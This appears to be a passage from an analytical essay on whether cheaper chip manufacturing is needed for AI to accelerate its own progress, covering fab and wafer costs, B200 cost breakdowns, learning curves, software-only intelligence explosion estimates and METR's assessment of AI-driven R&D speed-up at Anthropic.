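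Those extra fabs could be the main effect. AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would be worth an enormous amount of money, and its owners would want chips to run it. The estimate leaves out this demand, which has already raised production by more than the three or four percentage points the engineer expects from AI. Epoch AI's figures, discussed earlier, imply that output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose by about 53% in 2025, though part of that may reflect higher prices or the use of previously idle machines. ASML's low-NA output is rising by almost half in 2026.

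Because of ASML's shortfall, customers who are willing to pay still have to wait. But the past two years show that the wait depends partly on how badly people want the chips.

Running more experiments at once would also help. Fabs carry wafers in batches of up to 25, and engineers can give each wafer different settings. An AI system that generated many more plausible ideas than a human team could test more of them in each round. Each test wafer replaces one the fab could have sold, so this also costs money. The toolmaker Applied Materials is spending $5 billion on a research centre in Silicon Valley, due to open in 2026. It says the centre will give chipmakers faster cycles of learning and bring new technologies into production much sooner, but the centre has no results yet.

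The Samsung engineer names several developments that would count against the estimate but sees no plausible path to any of them. One is a simulation accurate enough to predict yield without running any wafers. The engineer thinks this would need an essentially perfect model of physics at the nanometre scale, which is probably true, but a less accurate simulation would still help if it ruled out half of the bad experiments. That would cut the number of rounds, and the example shows how valuable that is. The simulation could be wrong quite often and still be useful, because running the wafers would reveal its mistakes.

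Another test is whether ASML goes from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The engineer would take that as a sign that the limits in manufacturing are mostly organisational rather than physical. ASML plans to reach about 110 in two years, with human engineers doing most of the work. That is a third of the increase the test requires, though the faster machine models would add somewhat more wafer output. Reaching 110 would not meet the test, but the plan suggests that some of the limit was organisational.

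The engineer would also reconsider if AI made concrete reach full strength in hours, but a better test would be whether AI could shorten the months of installing and adjusting machines. Faster concrete would save about a month per pour, and chipmakers can put up buildings in advance.

The engineer also asks for examples from other industries in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error. Micron still runs the wafers and has only become better at learning from them, so its shorter development times are not an example. But reducing the number of trials would damage the growth estimate almost as much as eliminating them, so the engineer is again asking for more than is necessary.

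A new method of lithography that bypassed EUV would have the largest effect. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the industry has already considered X-rays and rejected them twice. Electron beams can draw very fine patterns but are far too slow, although machines with thousands of beams might change that. The post also observes that chipmakers mostly improve by trying small changes rather than working from theory. This could mean that theory doesn't help much in a fab. It could equally mean that people haven't done the theoretical work because it was too hard for them, in which case a much better theorist might find a great deal.

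Even a good new machine would take years to affect chip output. ASML recorded two sales of its high-NA machines in 2024 and four in 2025. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), published in July, reports that Intel has begun high-volume production with them for certain layers of some of its laptop processors. High-NA is a refinement of ASML's existing EUV technology, and it still took about two years to get from the first recorded sales to a high-volume product. An entirely different method would also need new masks, new light-sensitive materials and new suppliers. So for the first few years, AI would increase chip output mainly by getting more good chips out of machines that fabs already own.

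## What AI computing costs, and how much of that is manufacturing

When a fab gets more good chips out of the same machines, each chip costs less. How much this lowers the price of AI computing depends on manufacturing's share of that price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with a reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. Even the $6,400 includes the profits of the companies that make the parts.

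### The cost of a wafer

Most of the cost of a leading-edge wafer comes from the fab and its machines:

cost per wafer = cost of fab and machines / wafers made over their life + running costs per wafer

The technology analyst Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and $28 to 30 billion for its 2-nanometre process and the A16 variant. Chipmakers commonly write off their machines over about five years. A fab of this size running at full capacity makes 3 million wafers in that time, so capital costs about $5,300 per wafer at 5 nanometres and $9,700 at 2 nanometres. If the newer fab ran at only 80% of capacity, the figure would rise to about $12,100, which is why chipmakers put up with long queues of customers.

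TSMC doesn't publish running costs (materials, electricity, maintenance and staff) for each process, but they can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia pays $17,000 for a wafer on 4NP, a version of the 5-nanometre process. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 59.9% in 2025. At that margin, each of these wafers would cost about $6,800 to make. Subtracting $5,300 for capital leaves about $1,500 for running the fab. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because the inputs come from different sources, but capital is clearly the larger part.

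The average TSMC wafer is much cheaper. TSMC (2026) reported shipping 15.0 million wafers in 2025 on revenue of $122.4 billion, 86% of which came from wafers, according to the company's accounts. That is about $7,000 per wafer, including about $2,800 in production costs if wafers earned the company's average margin. The average includes wafers made with older processes, often in fabs whose machines TSMC has already written off. Once a machine is written off, the recorded cost of a wafer drops sharply without any improvement in manufacturing.

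By the same calculation, revenue per wafer rose about 16% from 2024 to 2025, while production cost per wafer rose about 6%. Both increases partly reflect a shift towards advanced processes. TSMC kept the difference as profit, so chip buyers don't necessarily benefit when manufacturing costs fall relative to prices.

### What a better yield is worth

Two formulas turn the cost of a wafer into the cost of a working chip:

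cost per good chip = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × yield)

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The yield formula assumes that fatal defects occur at random across the wafer. Multiplying a chip's area by the defect density gives the average number of defects per chip, and the exponential gives the chance that a chip has none.

If a $20,000 wafer has room for 60 chips of 8 square centimetres each, and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average chip has 0.8 defects and 45% of the chips have none. The fab gets about 27 good chips at $740 each. Halving the defect density raises the share of defect-free chips to 67%, which gives the fab about 40 good chips at $500 each. Halving it again would add only another nine good chips.

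These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 40 to 70% for the B200's dies, which are about this size, and that corresponds to between 0.045 and 0.115 defects per square centimetre. (Real chips often do better than the formula suggests, because designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones.)

A B200 contains two such dies, so halving the defects would save about $480 per chip, or 1.4% of a $35,000 selling price. The extra output would be worth far more if Nvidia could sell it. Each wafer would provide 13 more good dies, enough for six or seven more B200s, and Nvidia would earn about $190,000 more per wafer after paying for their memory, packaging and other parts. If it had no buyers for the extra chips, it would order a third fewer wafers, saving about $6,500 per wafer in its original order.

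So when capacity is short, getting 50% more chips from the same factory is worth about thirty times the cost saving. But Nvidia would also need memory and packaging for the extra chips, and in 2025 both were scarcer than logic wafers.

Designers can get the same improvement in yield without changing the fab if they split each chip into two halves of 4 square centimetres and join them in the package. A defect then spoils only half as much silicon. At the original 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 67% of the halves work, enough for about 40 complete chips per wafer. However, joining the halves costs money and adds a step that can fail.

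### From the chip to the data centre

Memory is the most expensive part of a B200. Epoch AI prices its 192 gigabytes at about $15 each, or $2,900 in total. The two logic dies, which do the computing, cost $900 together. Packaging costs $1,100, and packages that fail add another $1,000 or so, because the dies and memory inside them can't be recovered. The cost of failed packages is very uncertain, ranging from $420 to $1,700, because Epoch AI considers packaging yields from 65 to 95% plausible.

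As Epoch AI notes, component costs leave out networking, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land. The table adds these costs. The assumptions, all round numbers, are that the chip's share of the server and network costs $15,000 and that the chip needs two kilowatts of data-centre capacity, which costs $10 million per megawatt to build and lasts 15 years. The chip is also assumed to run for five years on electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

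| Part of the cost | Per B200 | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 1% |
| Memory | $2,900 | 5% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 2% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 2% |
| Board, power delivery and assembly | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's markup, at a price of $35,000 | $28,600 | 45% |
| Rest of the server and network | $15,000 | 24% |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $7,000 | 11% |
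| Electricity | $6,000 | 10% |
| **Total over five years** | **$63,000** | |

Making the chip accounts for about a tenth of the total, and some of that tenth is the suppliers' profit. If their gross margin averages 50%, which is less than TSMC's, a B200 costs about $3,200 to produce.

The markup of roughly 80% of the price is an estimate for a single chip. Nvidia's overall margin is somewhat lower because it earns less on the other parts of servers and racks. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Research, sales and administration took up 8% of revenue, which left an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

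Suppose better manufacturing halved the cost of every component. If Nvidia passed on only the dollars it saved, the chip's price would fall by 9% and the total cost of running it by 5%. If Nvidia instead kept the same percentage margin, the price would halve and the total cost would fall by 28%. The outcome depends on how much competition Nvidia faces, which the fab has little influence over.

Production costs are currently rising. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which implies that production cost per dollar of sales will rise by about 13%. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year beginning in early 2027.

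### Rock's law and the learning curve

According to Rock's law, the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. Bajarin's estimates rise about 1.8-fold between the start of 5-nanometre production in 2020 and the start of 2-nanometre production in late 2025. At that rate, the cost doubles only about every six years. But he compares fabs of equal capacity, and typical fabs have also become more expensive because companies build larger ones.

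A more expensive fab doesn't necessarily make more expensive chips. If the capital cost per wafer rises 1.8 times but each wafer also holds 1.8 times as many transistors, the capital cost per transistor stays the same. Chipmakers have also saved money by reusing machines. Bajarin puts reuse at 60 to 70% in the last major transition, but says it is falling sharply at the newest processes because the new transistor structure and power wiring make much of the old equipment obsolete.

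TSMC can afford this largely because of its operating profit, which was about $62 billion in 2025. It plans to spend up to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to 张's Chinese report on its third-quarter results, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%*. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five.

Experience pushes costs down. Wright's law, first observed in aircraft factories, relates the cost of a product to how many units a manufacturer has ever made. Steve Newman describes it in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay that doubts AI will improve itself explosively. Each time the total number of aircraft doubled, the labour needed to build one fell by 20%. In general,

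cost of the *N*th unit = cost of the first × *N*^(−*b*)

where a larger *b* means faster learning. Estimates for chips usually put the fall in cost at 20 to 30% per doubling. At 20%, costs halve after about three doublings, and at 30% after about two.

If cumulative output of advanced wafers grew as fast as yearly output did in 2025 (about 53%), a 20% learning rate would cut costs by about 13% a year without any help from AI. Demand for AI chips first raises output, which then makes manufacturing cheaper, the reverse of the order in the original claim.

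The 13% is probably too high, though. Much of the learning starts over with each new process. A curve fitted to past data may also count savings from research as savings from experience. As Newman points out, equal percentage gains also get harder, because each one requires twice as much as the one before.

### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

For about five decades, each new process made transistors cheaper. Bajarin argues that this has ended. In his model of a large AI die, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and nearly the same at 3 nanometres. He expects them to cost about $11 on the later A16 process, though plausibly anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident in the increase than in the exact figures.

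His starting point looks about right. Epoch AI puts the B200's logic at $900, and the chip has 208 billion transistors, which works out at $4.30 per billion. The $11 is harder to check. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of 2-nanometre chips. That is consistent with costlier transistors, but new processes usually lower margins at first, while yields are still improving.

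Part of the increase may also be profit. Bajarin's estimate depends on wafer prices, and TSMC's gross margin has risen from 56.1% in 2024 to over 66%. If production costs stayed the same, that change would raise prices by about 30%, which would explain only part of the doubling from $5.40 to $11.

Computing can get cheaper even if transistors don't. Somala, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. More expensive transistors can also pay for themselves by using less power. Doubling the cost of a B200's logic would add $900, but a new process that cut power use by 25 to 30%, as TSMC expects its A14 process to do, could save up to about $3,500 on electricity and data-centre construction.

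The cost of producing a unit of compute has fallen much less, judging by spending on components. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Spending grew 2.4-fold, while the total compute of the chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On these figures, a unit of compute cost only about 5% less to make in 2025 than in 2024, or perhaps 15% less after allowing for the H200 chips that Nvidia made but didn't sell.

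A fall of 5 to 15% in production cost is hard to reconcile with a 49% gain in performance per dollar, though the periods differ and buyers may have shifted towards chips with lower markups. Both figures are still evidence against reading (b), that AI hardware cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make. Performance per dollar has been doubling every 1.7 years with human designers, while production costs have fallen slowly and transistor costs have hardly fallen at all.

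### When one improvement pays for the next

Newman uses a simple example to show why the savings from one manufacturing improvement often fail to pay for research into the next. A company spends $10 million a year making its product, then spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to get its money back, even before interest.

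payback time = research cost / (yearly production cost × share saved)

The result depends heavily on the company's size. TSMC's production costs were about $49 billion in 2025, so a 3% saving would be worth nearly $1.5 billion a year. Such an improvement would surely cost TSMC far more than $5 million, but even at $1.5 billion it would pay for itself in about a year.

Even if one improvement pays for itself quickly, further improvements may not be worth making. Imagine a chipmaker with production costs of $500 million a year, where each improvement cuts those costs by 3% and is useful for five years before a new manufacturing process replaces it. Each improvement is then worth about $75 million. Suppose the first costs $5 million and each further one costs twice as much as the last. The company will pay for the first four, at $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, but not for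 the fifth, at $80 million. Its production costs will have fallen by 11%.

If AI made all of this research ten times cheaper, the company would make seven improvements instead of four, and its costs would fall by 19%. It would gain only three improvements because the research gets harder so quickly that it soon uses up the savings.

The company would make more progress if its output grew. If production doubled between improvements, the value of each saving would also double and keep up with the rising cost of research. Growth in the chip market had this effect for decades, and the AI boom is having it now.

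Newman's calculation also counts only cost savings, so it underestimates the value of improvements in a fab that has sold all its output. In the yield example, the extra chips were worth about thirty times the cost saving. At that ratio, a project that would take 16 years to pay for itself through cost savings alone would do so in about seven months. Much of the gain would go to the chip's designer, though, because foundries usually charge by the wafer. TSMC would have to raise its prices to get a share.

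### How much cheaper compute could get without better factories

Nvidia's markup is much larger than the cost of making the chip, so competition could lower the price of compute more than any manufacturing advance could. The table uses the same B200 and keeps the cost of the server, building and electricity at $28,000.

| Situation | Price of the chip | Total over five years | Total cheaper by a factor of |
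|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $35,000 | $63,000 | |
| Nvidia's gross margin on the chip falls to 50% | $12,800 | $40,800 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia sells the chip for what its parts cost | $6,400 | $34,400 | 1.8 |
| Suppliers give up a 50% margin as well | $3,200 | $31,200 | 2.0 |

If half of the $15,000 for the server and network is also profit, and sellers gave that up too, the total would fall to about $24,000. Today's total is 2.7 times as high. Sellers couldn't keep prices that low for long, because Nvidia would have no money for research and TSMC would lose the profits it uses to build fabs. Nvidia could cut its prices further than TSMC could. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter, about twice what TSMC spent on plant and equipment in its third quarter.

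A large AI developer can avoid part of the markup by designing its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs and OpenAI with Jalapeño. If AI made chip design quick and cheap, more companies could do this, and the price of compute could fall without any change in the factories.

But a lower price alone doesn't increase total compute, which requires making more chips or better ones. While fabs, memory makers and packaging plants are at full capacity, a lower price mainly changes who gets the chips. These suppliers could also raise their own prices and take the profit that Nvidia lost.

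Falling margins can also make compute cheaper only once, because there is then no profit left to remove. That reduction, by a factor of 2 to 2.7, equals about two years of progress at the 49% a year that Somala measured. In a feedback loop, it would bring forward one or two doublings without speeding up later ones.

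## Whether software gains make the condition unnecessary

A developer can also get more out of its existing chips by repeatedly improving its software. If a better training method needs half as much arithmetic to produce an equally good model, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Researchers call compute multiplied by software efficiency "effective compute". Reading (a) is the claim that AI as a whole cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make. It would be false if AI could keep raising software efficiency quickly by itself.

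### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI could improve rapidly through software alone. They imagine AI systems that can do all the research at a leading AI company, and they hold the company's stock of chips constant to see how much better software could make AI without more hardware.

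The company would suddenly have an enormous research staff, because the compute needed to train a model is enough to run a great many copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person one working day. That equals the output of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. Forethought warns that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

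Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guess that an automated workforce would shorten that to a month or two. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. The doubling times keep shrinking, and their total approaches eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doubling times grow from two months to three and then to four and a half.

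The returns are about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 in the slowing one. The table shows how long software would take to improve if the first doubling took a month and nothing else limited progress.

| Returns to software research | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
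| 2 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Forethought estimates that the returns have been about 1 to 4. The most relevant measurement comes from image recognition, where the central estimate is 1.4 and the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that this measurement misses, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities, each of which might double the figure. Because researchers were getting more compute every year while this progress happened, Eth and Davidson lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

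That range covers almost every outcome in the table. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty intervals for two of the three extend well below one. Averaging the underlying parameters gives returns of 1.386, the value used in the earlier example of production delays. If returns stayed at that level and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that past growth in compute probably inflated these estimates, although other omissions could have made them too low.

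Even returns below one could produce a burst of progress. If returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve 128-fold in about 20 months before slowing to today's pace of one doubling every six months. Without that burst, it would improve about tenfold in the same time. So (a) could fail for a year or two even if software progress eventually slowed, provided that automated researchers did achieve the first doubling in a month.

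### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Software gains might not start quickly, because AI research depends on experiments, which need compute. A company with millions of automated researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas but could not run more experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, since a baker who runs short of one can use more of the other. Dough and ovens are complements, since extra dough is useless when the oven is full. Economists often describe the relationship with this formula, where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, *F* is the research effort they produce together and γ is the weight on compute:

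*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. If σ is one, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). The table shows what happens if labour rises a thousandfold, compute stays the same and the two inputs have equal weight.

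| σ | Relationship | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | perfect complements | none |
| 0.5 | complements | 2-fold |
| 1 | borderline | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | substitutes | 330-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips can never more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion without more chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so much easier that a human team of constant size could set one off. They consider that implausible. If compute and researchers are substitutes, an explosion only requires returns to research effort above one.

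They estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The size of this response gives an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

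Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because models had grown and testing an idea at close to full size took far more compute in 2024 than in 2016. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

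The answers differ because raw compute got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. In either case, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That growing share suggests that compute can replace other inputs if its price was falling, but that the companies cannot manage without it if its price was rising.

Neither estimate is reliable. The raw-compute estimate changed completely when Whitfill and Wu allowed for model size, though it should have changed little. The experiment-based estimate has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

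The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error of the same factor every year would matter little, because it would not affect how spending responded to prices, but an error that changed over the decade could invalidate the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

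The disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers might also catch bugs before a run, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. That doesn't help a company whose experiments must grow with its largest model, because the same gain also lets it train a larger one. But if AI gets better at extrapolating from small experiments, the experiment-based estimate becomes much less discouraging.

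Some algorithms, though, such as the transformer behind today's language models, bring large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. A company at that limit would gain nothing from further algorithmic ideas unless it got new chips. They add that researchers may have found such algorithms mostly because they expected more compute every year. A company that knew its chip supply was fixed would look for different algorithms.

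### Work that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of compute, a company can't run all of its research at once. Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026) that however many engineers join a factory's team, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, several times over. Standard growth models omit this constraint and assume that enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

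Trammell adds a limit to the models. Research effort is useful only up to the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

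AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But copies of the same model also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he disputes that past growth rates are enough to predict when it will happen.

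More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Trammell notes that shortening it takes a technological advance, such as faster chips. Training runs are the clearest example, since they can take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers can use software gains to shorten them. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

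### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these arguments by asking how strong the feedback is now. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour or training compute. Most of the authors are economists, and the lead author works at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

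returns to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The capability measure in this analysis is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies returns of one, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. So for progress to keep accelerating, each 4.5-point gain has to more than double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

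The estimated actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work, but in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a gain of more than tenfold.

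Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. The estimate also covers only people's own tasks, while research effort includes compute for experiments, which a faster programmer does not increase. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and they believe the figure has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

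The threshold also depends on the returns to research. It would be about 31% if the returns were 0.5, but only about 8% if they were two, the top of Forethought's range for fixed chips, and the 9% would already exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would put the returns at about two. "Below the threshold" is therefore a reasonable best guess for 2025 and early 2026, but it depends on an estimate of the returns that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

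If progress did cross the threshold, it might not stay there. AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making kernels more efficient. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast, and then something else limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. (Davidson and colleagues' model of several sectors, discussed earlier, adds the feedback from wider economic growth, which this calibration leaves out.)

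### What changed in 2026

The best evidence that the feedback has strengthened comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

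METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

However, Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing. METR found that compute did not grow fast enough to explain the *extra* speed. That doesn't show how much progress Anthropic would make without new chips, since the underlying progress may have depended on them.

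A rival explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning as OpenAI, but later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for running models.

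METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. Increased training compute probably helped too. But Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that under standard assumptions this implies each researcher's output at least doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. AI very probably speeds up Anthropic's research, but whether it accounts for most of the acceleration is much less certain.

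OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

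Chips may explain much of this jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of human research at once and train larger models on compute it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation that others have to improve on, not as an established fact. If it is right, the jump came from delayed hardware gains and is weak evidence about automated research.

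Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published his own company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests, as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

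Both companies were using more compute than before, so neither case tests software progress on fixed hardware. METR (2026) made the general point in July that crediting progress to AI requires separating out the contributions of human research and training compute, and that the result appears only after the gains are already in a model.

### If compute turns out to be the bottleneck

If researchers and compute are substitutes and returns stay above one, (a) fails regardless of what happens in chip factories. An AI company could go through many rounds of improvement before a new fab opened. The evidence is consistent with this outcome but doesn't establish it.

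Suppose instead that the pessimistic estimate is right and automated researchers can't do without full-size experiments. Progress then depends on how fast the supply of compute grows, but that supply can grow without the cheaper chip manufacturing that (a) requires. In 2025 buyers got far more compute by paying for more wafers, although the cost of producing each unit of compute fell only slightly. A company that makes a lot of money from better AI can keep doing that for as long as manufacturers have capacity to sell.

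The company also has to decide how to use its new chips. If it puts all of them into training a larger model, it gets a better model but can't run any more experiments at that model's size. It could move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue, and it could do so only until no chips were left serving customers.

Better chip designs would relieve the bottleneck even if manufacturing didn't get cheaper. The revised version of OpenAI's Jalapeño does about 25% more work per watt on the same manufacturing process, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could run more experiments. Designs that run each calculation faster would also shorten the sequential work that Trammell describes. But such gains eventually run out if the manufacturing process stays the same. So if compute is a strict bottleneck, (a) is more plausible over several product generations than over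 the next one or two.

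## Which measurements would show the loop starting

Reading (d) is the claim that cheaper manufacturing would be an early sign of AI hardware improving itself. A measurement can serve as an early sign if it changes before hardware starts improving unusually fast and rarely changes that much for other reasons. Chip costs seem to meet both conditions poorly. The cost of a transistor changes mainly when a new process arrives, years after the research behind it. Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience, receive subsidies or finish paying for their machines.

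### Nine measures

Analysts can measure cost per wafer, per transistor or per unit of compute. Wafer cost means little by itself, because a more expensive wafer may hold more and better transistors. A quality-adjusted price index accounts for such improvements, so a chip that does twice the work for the same money counts as a halving of the price.

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of this kind for computing. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, after inflation. He probably means that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by about 53% a year, because a 53% annual fall in cost would total 24 orders of magnitude, and the whole axis of his chart covers only 16. Somala's figure of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023 is very close, so the recent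 pace is ordinary by the standard of the past 80 years.

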